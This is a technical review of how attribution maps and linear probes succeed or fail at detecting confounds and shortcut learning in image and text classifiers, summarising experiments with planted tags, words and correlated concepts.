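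In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested only a perfect correlation between sentence pattern and subject domain. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each domain its own pattern. The models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40 to 51% in another domain's pattern. Accuracy fell by 54 points for the largest model (13 billion parameters) and 51 points for the smallest (one billion). Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the familiar pattern lowered accuracy only slightly, to between 90 and 93%.

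## Attribution maps on images and text with a planted confound

A correct attribution map shows which features the model relies on. Researchers have found maps that miss a confound the model uses and maps that highlight one it ignores.

### How the methods assign scores

The simplest maps use gradients. For an output f and pixel values x_i, the gradient ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes with pixel i. A plain saliency map shows the size of this rate at every pixel, and SmoothGrad averages the rate over several copies of the image with added noise. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each layer as it works back from the output to the pixels. Its maps look sharper, but they no longer show the model's gradient.

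An important pixel can have a gradient close to zero if the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient over m steps on the way to the real image:

score_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i, taken at b + (k/m)(x − b).

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of coarse grids A_k. Each grid has high values where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight α_k, computes max(0, Σ α_k·A_k) and stretches the result to the size of the image. Its maps are therefore blurred, and a small tag may fill only part of one cell.

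LIME and SHAP need no gradients. LIME divides the input into patches or words, hides random subsets of them and records the model's outputs. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were visible, and the weights of this linear model are the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A part's score is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the parts could appear. With only two parts, a core region and a confound, the confound's score is

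½[v(confound) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(core)]

where v is the model's output when only the named parts are visible.

A model can't run on half an image, so the method has to fill in the hidden parts. Suppose a model's output equals the core feature, +1 or −1, and ignores the confound. If hidden parts get a fixed neutral value, the confound's score is zero at every correlation strength ρ. If they get the value predicted from the visible parts, a visible confound of +1 gives an expected output of ρ, and the confound's score is ρ/2. This error grows linearly with ρ, and at ρ = 1 the unused confound gets half the credit. Fixed values avoid the error but create images unlike any in the training data, on which the model's output may be erratic.

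Attribution methods also differ in how they score a missing tag, even when implemented correctly. Suppose a linear classifier gives the tag a weight w, half of the patients are sick, and the tag's value is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The gradient is w in both cases. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, gives w for a tag and 0 for an empty corner. Shapley values measured against the average image give w(1 − p/2) for a tag and −wp/2 for an empty corner, where p is the share of sick patients with a tag. At p = 100%, the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign.

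### Chest X-rays at five levels of contamination

Sun and colleagues ran their X-ray experiment with three confounds: the hospital tag, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in an X-ray machine's light path can cause, and a slanted occlusion across the lower part of the image. They used the same five levels of contamination p, from 0 to 100%, for each confound.

They explained a standard ResNet-50 classifier with Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which alters the image so that the model would classify it differently. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then predicts the disease from that map with logistic regression. Attri-Net's explanation is part of the model, while the other five methods are applied to a model after training.

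The first measure of the maps, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the confound's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution scores. It should be 0 at p = 0 and rise as the classifier comes to rely on the confound. The second is the similarity between the maps for the same image with and without the confound, measured by normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns. It should be high at p = 0 and fall as p increases, because the map should change when the reason for the classifier's prediction changes.

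SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to this ideal, with high sensitivity and low similarity when p was above zero. SHAP did extremely well on tags but struggled with the bright lines. It scores whole patches, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a patch can completely cover a small tag, though it could not cover a long thin line. Attri-Net had the best balance across the three confounds, and in the bright-line examples only its maps showed the lines in a way people could interpret. LIME and Gifsplanation did worse than both, and the gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, performed poorly.

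Guided Backpropagation's sensitivity was about the same at p = 0 as at higher values, and earlier tests of saliency maps suggest why. According to *RoentMod* (2025), a study of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, some maps barely change when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones, so they may show the edges in an image and little about the model's decision. Such maps could highlight a pasted tag because of its sharp edges, whether or not the classifier uses it.

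The sensitivity measure makes it hard to tell gradual from sudden changes. If the tag's score in the map rises steadily with p, sensitivity stays near zero until the tag's pixels enter the top 10%, then jumps towards 1 and stays there, however much more the model comes to rely on the tag. A map of random scores would have a sensitivity of 0.1, and sensitivity can never reach 1 for a confound that covers more than a tenth of the image.

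Another problem is that different points on a curve are based on different kinds of image. Each evaluation scores up to 100 images, all chosen because their predicted class changed with the confound. This guarantees that the confound affected the prediction, but only borderline patients change class when a classifier relies slightly on the tag, while clear cases also change when it relies on the tag heavily.

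Some points at p = 100% are missing because no image changed class. This is surprising, since a classifier that depends completely on the confound should change its predictions most readily. A sudden failure would also be easiest to see at this setting. Measuring the change in predicted probability would have kept these images in the comparison and given a separate measure of reliance at each p. Without that measure, the evidence that reliance grew is the rising classification score.

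Even so, Sun and colleagues report no contamination level above which SHAP or Attri-Net broke down, and SHAP's weakness depended on the shape of the confound.

### Sweeps with a natural confound and with an unmarked test image

Many real confounds, unlike a pasted tag, have no known position in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's sex as the confound. The target is blond hair in CelebA photographs and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert X-rays. Each training set has 10,000 images, of which 0.5, 10, 20, 30 or 40% are counterexamples, corresponding to ρ = 0.99, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the common scale.

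The method, called OSCAR, compares maps from three models: the audited model, a classifier trained to predict sex, and a balanced model trained for the original task on data in which target and sex are nearly unrelated. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average Grad-CAM score, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then computes the partial correlation between the audited model's ranking and the sex classifier's, controlling for the balanced model's ranking. At ρ = 0.99, the partial correlation with a ResNet-50 network was 0.96 for CelebA and 0.91 for CheXpert. With InceptionV3, it was 0.85 and 0.79.

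As counterexamples became more common, the partial correlation fell and worst-group accuracy rose, so Grad-CAM maps pooled over a whole dataset tracked the change in reliance over most of the range. A simple classifier could still predict sex from the audited ResNet-50's activations almost as well at ρ = 0.2 as at 0.99, so the change in reliance was not due to the model losing that information.

At the low end of the range, the partial correlation approached zero for CheXpert but became negative for CelebA. Achara and colleagues attribute the difference to the cues for sex being more localised in photographs of faces. The audited and balanced models may also have become so alike that little difference was left to analyse. A correlation coefficient ignores the size of the differences it compares, so very small differences can produce a strongly negative value. The sweep has no setting between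 0.8 and 0.99, and the auditor must already suspect that sex is the confound and have labels for it.

A more basic limit is that a map of a test image can't show a confound that appears only in the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with photographs of sheep and cows. The researchers put a red square in the corner of training images of sheep and left the test images unaltered. They then looked for the training images that most influenced a prediction and mapped the important pixels in those. As they increased the share of sheep with a square, the model became less accurate on sheep without one and the square received more attribution in the training images, so the scores again rose with the model's reliance on the square.

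### Known attributions at a fixed correlation

Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on bird images whose labels were random with respect to the birds, so the classifiers had to use a planted watermark, blur, noise, or change in brightness or hue. For a nearly perfect classifier, almost all of the attribution should fall within the altered region. None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put it there. SHAP came closest, but when the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP assigned it 69% of the attribution on average, compared with 40% for random scores.

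The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although in these models an unmarked image was just as strong a sign of the other class. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more attribution than smaller ones, even though the models depended on both. On this evidence, SHAP is least helpful for finding artifacts that auditors can't easily see, which are the ones they need the most help with.

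In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r, the probability of keeping an image's original label, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This changed how well the bird itself predicted the label. The alteration always went with the positive label, so the confound's correlation stayed at 1 and the experiment is not a correlation sweep, although it resembles one.

When the bird also predicts the label, a model can use either feature, and no single attribution is correct. The Shapley formula still sets a minimum for the alteration's share. Let v now be the accuracy that the classifier reaches with only the named features. It is 0.5 with neither feature, 1 with the alteration alone or with both, and at most r with the bird alone. The alteration's score is then at least

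½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − r) = ½(1.5 − r).

The two scores add up to 0.5, so the alteration's share is at least 1.5 − r. This minimum falls from 100% at r = 0.5 to 50% at r = 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained 120 models, all with over 95% accuracy, and compared their attribution maps with the permitted range. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell clearly as r rose, and plain gradients followed the permitted range only on images that had the watermark. The other alterations showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values. These methods therefore responded poorly to changes in the target's strength, so it is doubtful that they would respond well to changes in a confound's strength.

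### False alarms when there is nothing to find

Adebayo and colleagues trained the clean models on images without the planted artifact, and these models barely reacted to it afterwards. A correct map for such a model should leave the artifact unmarked even when it is in the image. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the artifact, using the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images look. The table gives the results for a text tag.

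| Method | Bone age: confounded model | Bone age: clean model | Knee: confounded model | Knee: clean model | Dogs: confounded model | Dogs: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

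Reliable maps would give far lower figures for clean models. In the dog task, the plain gradient map resembles the tag slightly more for the clean model than for the confounded one. Guided Backpropagation, which performs poorly on chest X-rays, gives the best match here when the model uses the tag, but it also produces the strongest false alarms.

However, it is unclear what counts as a high score on this measure. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity, partly because two images of random noise score close to zero. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same index to artificial maps on pictures of simple shapes, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of a perfect 1 against the ideal map. A high score may therefore reflect the general look of the maps. Comparing the scores of confounded and clean models on the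 same task is safer than reading either score alone, and in most of these comparisons the difference is small.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested for false alarms with simpler pictures. Its SMERF benchmark uses small black images that may contain a letter, a large box and a small box. The label follows a fixed rule, so the benchmark varies the complexity of the model's reasoning, not the strength of a correlation. Under the simplest rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. The letter and the small box appear in both classes and carry no information about the label if all combinations are equally common.

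Under such simple rules, most methods put more than half of their attribution on the relevant object on average, but Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the related DeConvNet did not. For all methods, the relevant object's share fell when the picture also contained an irrelevant object, although the model's rule had not changed. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this shift that the model uses the irrelevant object.

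More complex rules made the errors worse. In one, the large box decides the label if the small box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. Average attribution to the relevant objects was mostly below one half under these rules, and integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the model followed. The scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. A real model may also combine a confound with other features conditionally, and a benchmark in which one artifact decides the label would overestimate how well the maps work on such a model.

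### Traffic signs on uninformative backgrounds

Attribution to the background may be correct, because a model may need the background to see an object's outline. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) examined this with six computer-generated sets of German traffic signs. In three of them, the background was correlated with the sign. For example, a wildlife warning appeared in nature and a warning of children in a town. The other three had random backgrounds. Within each group of three, the sets differed in how much the camera angle varied.

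They trained networks to recognise 82 kinds of sign and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the sign. The table gives the remaining share, which fell on the background, for networks trained on frontal views. They computed attributions for every network on the same test images, which showed signs in their usual surroundings.

| Network | Method | Background share after training on random backgrounds | Background share after training on correlated backgrounds |
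|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | SHAP | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | SHAP | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 | SHAP | 25.8% | 26.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM | 45.3% | 41.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 18.5% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 8.2% | 9.6% |

SHAP assigned about a third of ConvNeXt-Small's attribution to the background even when the background carried no information about the sign during training. Correlated backgrounds raised that share by less than three percentage points, to 36.7%. An auditor who saw only the higher figure might blame a spurious correlation for all of it. The choice of method mattered far more than the correlation, since SHAP and Grad-CAM differed by about 18 points for ResNet-50. For ConvNeXt-Small, Grad-CAM assigned less attribution to the background when it was informative than when it was not.

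The correlation's effect on the predictions was also small. After training on correlated frontal views, ConvNeXt-Small classified 99.89% of signs correctly on correlated backgrounds and 99.80% on random ones. A small increase in background attribution may therefore describe these networks accurately. The experiment can't show how attribution would grow under a stronger confound, because it has only two correlation settings, and in the correlated one the background indicates little more than whether a sign belongs in a town or in the countryside.

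The variety of shapes had a larger effect. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks only on round, only on triangular or only on rectangular signs, the background's share of the SHAP attribution fell by about three to eight points. They suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its surroundings to recognise its shape, which is unnecessary if all signs have the same shape. The experiment used only correlated backgrounds. The single-shape networks also had to distinguish only 25 kinds of sign instead of 82, so shape may not account for the whole difference. Varying the camera angle had no clear effect.

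### Planted words in text

For text, researchers can plant a word instead of a tag. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used two collections of film reviews and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts, into which they inserted invented words that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, two words always appeared and their order determined the label.

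They trained BERT, a transformer language model, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The resulting models classified nearly all the planted test examples correctly, while models trained on the original texts got only half of them right. Together, these results show that the resulting models used the planted words, so a good attribution method should rank those words above all others.

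The table shows precision on SST2, the collection of shorter film reviews. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that were planted, counting the top word in the single-word version and the top two in the ordered version.

| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
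| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, masked baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

A network represents each word as a vector, so a gradient method produces a vector for each word and has to reduce it to one score. For BERT, using the vector's length worked almost perfectly, while averaging its entries, which lets positive and negative values cancel, missed the planted word more often than not. Gradient times input was perfect on the single planted word for the LSTM but poor for BERT. Replacing integrated gradients' masked baseline with zeros lowered its precision on the single word for BERT from 0.71 to 0.29.

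Bastings and colleagues did not vary the correlation. The planted words determined the label whenever they appeared as the rule required. The overall correlation is still modest because only one training example in six is planted. In a balanced collection, if the single word counts as +1 or −1 when present and 0 when absent, its correlation with the label is √(1/6), or about 0.41. A model can therefore depend entirely on a word in the examples that contain it even when ρ for the whole dataset is moderate. An auditor who explains only typical texts would rarely encounter the word.

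Zhou and colleagues planted a subtler signal in beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review. Some researchers read these weights as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

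They also tested for false alarms by making the articles informative in only one half of each review. In the other half, every article was the same word, either "a" or "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones 12.6%. When they were in the first half, the figures were 15.9% and 5.9%, but the 15.9% varied greatly between runs. Attention therefore could not reliably distinguish perfectly correlated articles from uncorrelated ones.

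Rationale models did better. They select a few words, then classify the review from those words alone, so the explanation contains all of the classifier's input, though the classifier may not use every selected word. When all articles were informative, all but one faulty model selected them almost perfectly. When only half were informative, the models still selected mostly articles, including some of the uninformative ones.

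Natural text contains many correlations that a model might or might not use. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore searches for unknown shortcuts in text classifiers by first finding attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, then testing causally which of them the model relies on.

### Confounds that the auditor has not named

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which confound to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help an auditor who has no particular confound in mind. Such an auditor may see only images without the artifact, so the team compared the maps of confounded and clean models on such images. If the maps look alike, they won't alert the auditor to the confound.

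The researchers concluded that attribution maps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe in this way, but their numbers are less clear. The similarity between the two models' maps was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, which is weak on the study's own scale. The maps therefore did differ, but the study lacks a comparison between two clean models trained separately, so nobody can tell whether the confound caused the difference. When the artifact was a blurred background, the attribution methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

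Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripe without false alarms on clean models, but only when the user tested for them, and it failed on the blur. Influence functions, a third kind of explanation, rank training images by their effect on a prediction. For a confounded model, marked images rose in the ranking, but the auditor had to start from a marked test image and recognise what the top-ranked images had in common.

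In a user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants learned beforehand that the model might use spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Confounded model, no warning | Clean model, with warning | Confounded model, with warning |
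|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the confounded model. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores without the warning gave the confounded model a 3 and the clean model a 4, so these explanations did cause some doubt. But Adebayo and colleagues count a 3, the middle of the scale, as a failure to reject. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that users may also rate a correct map as bad because it highlights a shortcut where they expected the object.

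Cardozo and colleagues replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see, so they replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 confounded and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained the classifier to tell which kind of model each explanation came from. Then they tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

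On dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, the classifier was right for 72 to 83% of integrated-gradients maps, depending on the artifact. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered solid objects, it was right for at least 98%, although people looking at those maps would see no obvious sign of the confound. With influential training examples, its accuracy was 68 to 89% across both datasets, and with extracted concepts it was 57 to 74%.

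Most surprisingly, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could tell confounded models from clean ones using real 3dshapes maps of unmarked images from classes that had never contained the artifact. It was right for at least 98% of these images. Ideal maps of them should look the same for both kinds of model, because neither should respond to the artifact there, and the classifier did no better than chance on ideal maps that the researchers constructed. With the real maps, it must have used some other trace of how the models had been trained.

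This weakens the reply to Adebayo and colleagues. The trace may appear because a model saw marked images in training, even if it does not rely on the mark. A third group of models, trained on images with the artifact spread evenly over all classes, could separate the two explanations. The classifier also needed maps from dozens of models with the same artifact, each labelled as confounded or clean, and an auditor who could produce these would already know the confound. The two studies are compatible because people can miss a confound that leaves traces in the maps, and finding those traces by machine may require knowing the confound in advance.

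Both studies compare clean models with models trained to depend strongly on an artifact, and neither varies the strength of the correlation. The detection rates therefore describe an extreme case. They don't show how quickly the traces would fade if the artifact had exceptions or the models relied on it only partly.

Searching for groups of similar maps avoids the need for labelled models. SpRAy does this by clustering the attribution maps of many images so that a person can inspect each cluster for a shared shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that maps that looked clear to people did not necessarily produce useful clusters on CelebA. On a synthetic set of squares, poorer-looking maps often worked very well. Maps seemed to work when they were consistent within a group and different between groups. This supports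 the view of Cardozo and colleagues that readability is a bad guide to how much information a map contains.

Other researchers use edited images instead of attribution maps. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which attribution maps helped people judge a model's decisions no more than similar training images did. The paper's method changes one learned feature of an image at a time and keeps the changes that reverse the classifier's decision. In a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, it revealed a shortcut based on a central view down a receding railway track, which nobody had planted or named. A person still had to look at the edited pairs and decide that the track should not affect the classification.

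## Probes: what a concept score measures when its training data are confounded

Unlike an attribution map, a linear probe gives the whole input a single score for one concept, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. From the activations h that a frozen model computes for the input, the probe calculates

s(h) = w · h + b.

Training chooses w and b so that inputs with the concept score higher than inputs without it. Researchers usually check decodability on new examples, and if it is high, they treat the score as a measurement of the concept. A common measure of decodability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

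### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses two made-up scores to show why even perfect decodability is not enough. Let the target T and the confound N each be 0 or 1, and let

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

Under s₂, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive above every negative and have an AUROC of 1. But changing N alone shifts s₂ by α and leaves s₁ unchanged. If T is praise for the service, N is praise for the food and α is 0.8, rewriting only the sentence about the food can shift the "service" score by 80% as much as changing the service from bad to good would.

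When the scores are noisy, an auditor who compares the two probes on correlated data can choose the confounded one. Suppose α = 0.5 and both scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. On data with an agreement rate κ of 0.9, s₁ has an AUROC of 0.961 and the confounded score s₂ has 0.988, because the food helps to predict the service. On data where food and service are unrelated, s₂ falls to 0.933 and s₁ stays at 0.961.

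Klein asks whether the score measures the concept. Decodability doesn't settle that, nor does it settle the separate question of whether the model uses the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes decoded grammatical properties such as tense about equally well whether or not the model's task required them.

Probes can also be confounded when nobody has deliberately introduced a confound. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's activations to predict when people started work predicted their birth years more accurately than one trained to predict birth years. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary probes with vectors deliberately trained on features that accompany a concept but are not necessary for it, and concludes that accurate probes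 often rely heavily on such features.

### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

The proof by Kumar and colleagues that a probe can use a confound it does not need concerns max-margin probes. In their work, a classifier performs some main task, and a probe looks for another concept in the classifier's activations. That concept is the probe's target, and the main-task property is its confound. Their lemma has four premises:

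- The activations are frozen and disentangled, so some coordinates, z_t, carry only the target and the others, z_c, carry only the confound.
- A linear rule on z_t alone classifies every training example correctly.
- Training finds the max-margin classifier, and the activations are centred so that it needs no constant b.
- Some linear rule on z_c alone gives the correct target label for every margin point. The margin points are the training examples closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only z_t.

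Under these premises, the trained probe gives z_c some weight.

The proof starts from the best probe that uses only z_t, with its weights w_t scaled so that each margin point has an output of exactly 1 in the correct direction. Now rotate the weight vector by a small angle θ towards a direction e in z_c that classifies the margin points correctly, and keep its length the same. For an example with label y = ±1, the output in the correct direction becomes

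cos θ · y(w_t · z_t) + sin θ · ‖w_t‖ · y(e · z_c).

For a margin point, the rotation lowers the first term by about θ²/2 and raises the second in proportion to θ, so the gain exceeds the loss when θ is small enough. The other examples started above 1, and a small enough rotation keeps them there. The rotated probe therefore has a wider margin with weights of the same length, so the clean probe cannot have been the max-margin one.

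The correlation enters this argument only through the margin points, so a probe can fail abruptly as κ increases. Suppose the target and confound are each a single coordinate with values of exactly +1 and −1. Every example is then a margin point, including the counterexamples. Kumar and colleagues also proved that the premise about margin points is necessary when the target has only one coordinate, so this probe ignores the confound for 0.5 ≤ κ < 1. At κ = 1, it gives both coordinates equal weight.

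If the target coordinate varies in strength, one example may lie closer to the boundary than all the others. A single margin point always satisfies the lemma's premise, even at κ = 0.5, although the confound's weight may then have either sign. Real activations resemble this case more closely because many of their coordinates vary continuously. The lemma shows that such a probe will use the confound, but not how much. Whitening the activations first, as Holstege and colleagues propose, reduces that reliance.

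### Detecting a concept that is not there

Kumar and colleagues then tested what a probe finds when its concept is missing from the activations. In the first test, they probed for text length in a clean classifier trained on their number-word task, which did not require it to represent length. Each of the 1,000 texts had ten randomly chosen words, and the longer texts also had the word "pad" added ten times. In the second test, they used MultiNLI and probed for negation words in a classifier trained to detect contradiction using only examples without those words.

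They then trained probes for length and negation on data with different agreement rates. At κ = 0.5, probe accuracy was about 50%, which confirms that a linear probe could not find the concept. Accuracy rose with κ. In related runs on the same kind of clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues describe probe accuracy as proportional to κ.

One would expect this result from a probe that responds only to the confound. Its accuracy equals κ if the main-task feature is always right about the main task. If the feature is right 90% of the time, the probe's accuracy is 66% at κ = 0.7 and 82% at κ = 0.9. The false evidence for the concept grows linearly with ρ, starting from zero, so even mild correlation is not safe. If the feature is always right, an auditor who takes 70% accuracy as a sign that the concept is present would be wrong at κ = 0.7.

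The probe's accuracy on counterexamples would reveal the error, because a probe that uses only a perfect main-task feature gets every counterexample wrong, however high its overall accuracy. Kumar and colleagues compared accuracy on counterexamples with that of a probe trained on data with a constant main-task label, and found that the gap widened as κ increased.

The gap also widened when the concept was present. In that version of the length test, the probe was about 94.5% accurate at κ = 0.5 and more accurate at stronger correlations. The activations contained no more information about length than before, but the higher accuracy would have made an auditor more confident.

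### Klein's test of equally accurate probes

The detection experiment shows that the confound raises accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much the confound changes the score of a probe that also responds to its target. Klein measured this in four settings by editing the confound in the text and recording the change in the score.

| Setting | Target | Confound | Judged edits of the confound | Accepted edits |
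|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| BiasBios, short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews, negation | Negative opinion | A word such as "not" or "never" | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews, first person | Negative opinion | A word such as "I" or "my" | 1,083 | 68% |

The probes used activations from two frozen language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over all the tokens of a text. Klein trained the probes on samples of 2,000 texts with an agreement rate κ of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which corresponds to ρ = 0, 0.4 or 0.8. (Klein's paper uses ρ for the agreement rate.) At κ = 0.9, each sample contained about 200 counterexamples.

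For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes at seven depths of the network. Some used logistic regression with different penalties on large weights, and some used partial least squares, which first reduces the activations to a few directions that vary with the target. The simplest used the difference of means, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.

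Klein's main measure, called edit sensitivity here, is the average change in the score when an edit flips only the confound, divided by the average distance between the two target classes on uncorrelated data. It is positive if the score moves in the direction implied by the training correlation. A value of 0 means the edit causes no net shift, and a value of 1 means it moves the score as far as a change of target class does. The score T + αN has an edit sensitivity of α.

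Two other measures need labels for the confound but no edited texts. The first is the AUROC on counterexamples only, which in the noisy example above is 0.961 for the clean score and 0.81 for the confounded one. A high value does not prove that a probe is good, because a score of −N also ranks every counterexample correctly. The second is leakage, which measures how well the score predicts the confound among texts with the same target value. Leakage is the distance of the AUROC for that prediction from 0.5, and it is 0 for the clean score and 0.31 for the confounded one.

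### How far to trust the edits

An edit meant to change only the confound may change something else. Crowd workers had written the CEBaB edits. For the other settings, a language model swapped names and gendered words or made small replacements, such as "fails" for "doesn't work". Two language models then judged each pair without knowing which text had been edited. Klein kept an edit only if both models found that the target was unchanged, the text was still fluent, and there was no other major change in meaning. Both also had to agree that the confound had changed, except in the Amazon settings. There, Klein used a word list to check the confound, and the models instead had to agree that the opinion was equally strong.

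On CEBaB, where human labels exist, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all edits, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. In a separate test, Klein planted errors in accepted edits. Reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled text passed both judges at most 10% of the time. Two further language models rated 12 to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong, so small effects in that setting deserve little weight.

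Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and should not have changed the score. The median change was only 1 to 6% of the distance between classes, so most of the shifts below are too large to result from editing alone.

### Edit sensitivity at three agreement rates

The table shows the Qwen results for the standard probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best on test data with the same κ as the training data.

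| Setting | Best AUROC at κ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Edit sensitivity at κ = 0.5 | Edit sensitivity at κ = 0.7 | Edit sensitivity at κ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.924, 0.934, 0.966 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| BiasBios | 0.995, 0.995, 0.998 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.981, 0.985, 0.992 | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
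| Amazon, first person | 0.986, 0.988, 0.993 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

On CEBaB at κ = 0.9, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC, but their edit sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. Even the least sensitive probe's score moved more than halfway to the other service class when only the opinion of the food changed. On Gemma, the equivalent probes ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. The relative range was wider on BiasBios, where 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, and changing the subject's gender moved their scores by 9 to 42% of the distance between surgeon and nurse.

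The exact sizes for CEBaB depend on which edits are used. With all 210 human edits instead of only the accepted ones, the range for near-best Qwen probes at κ = 0.9 is 0.61 to 1.15. The ranking of the probes changes little.

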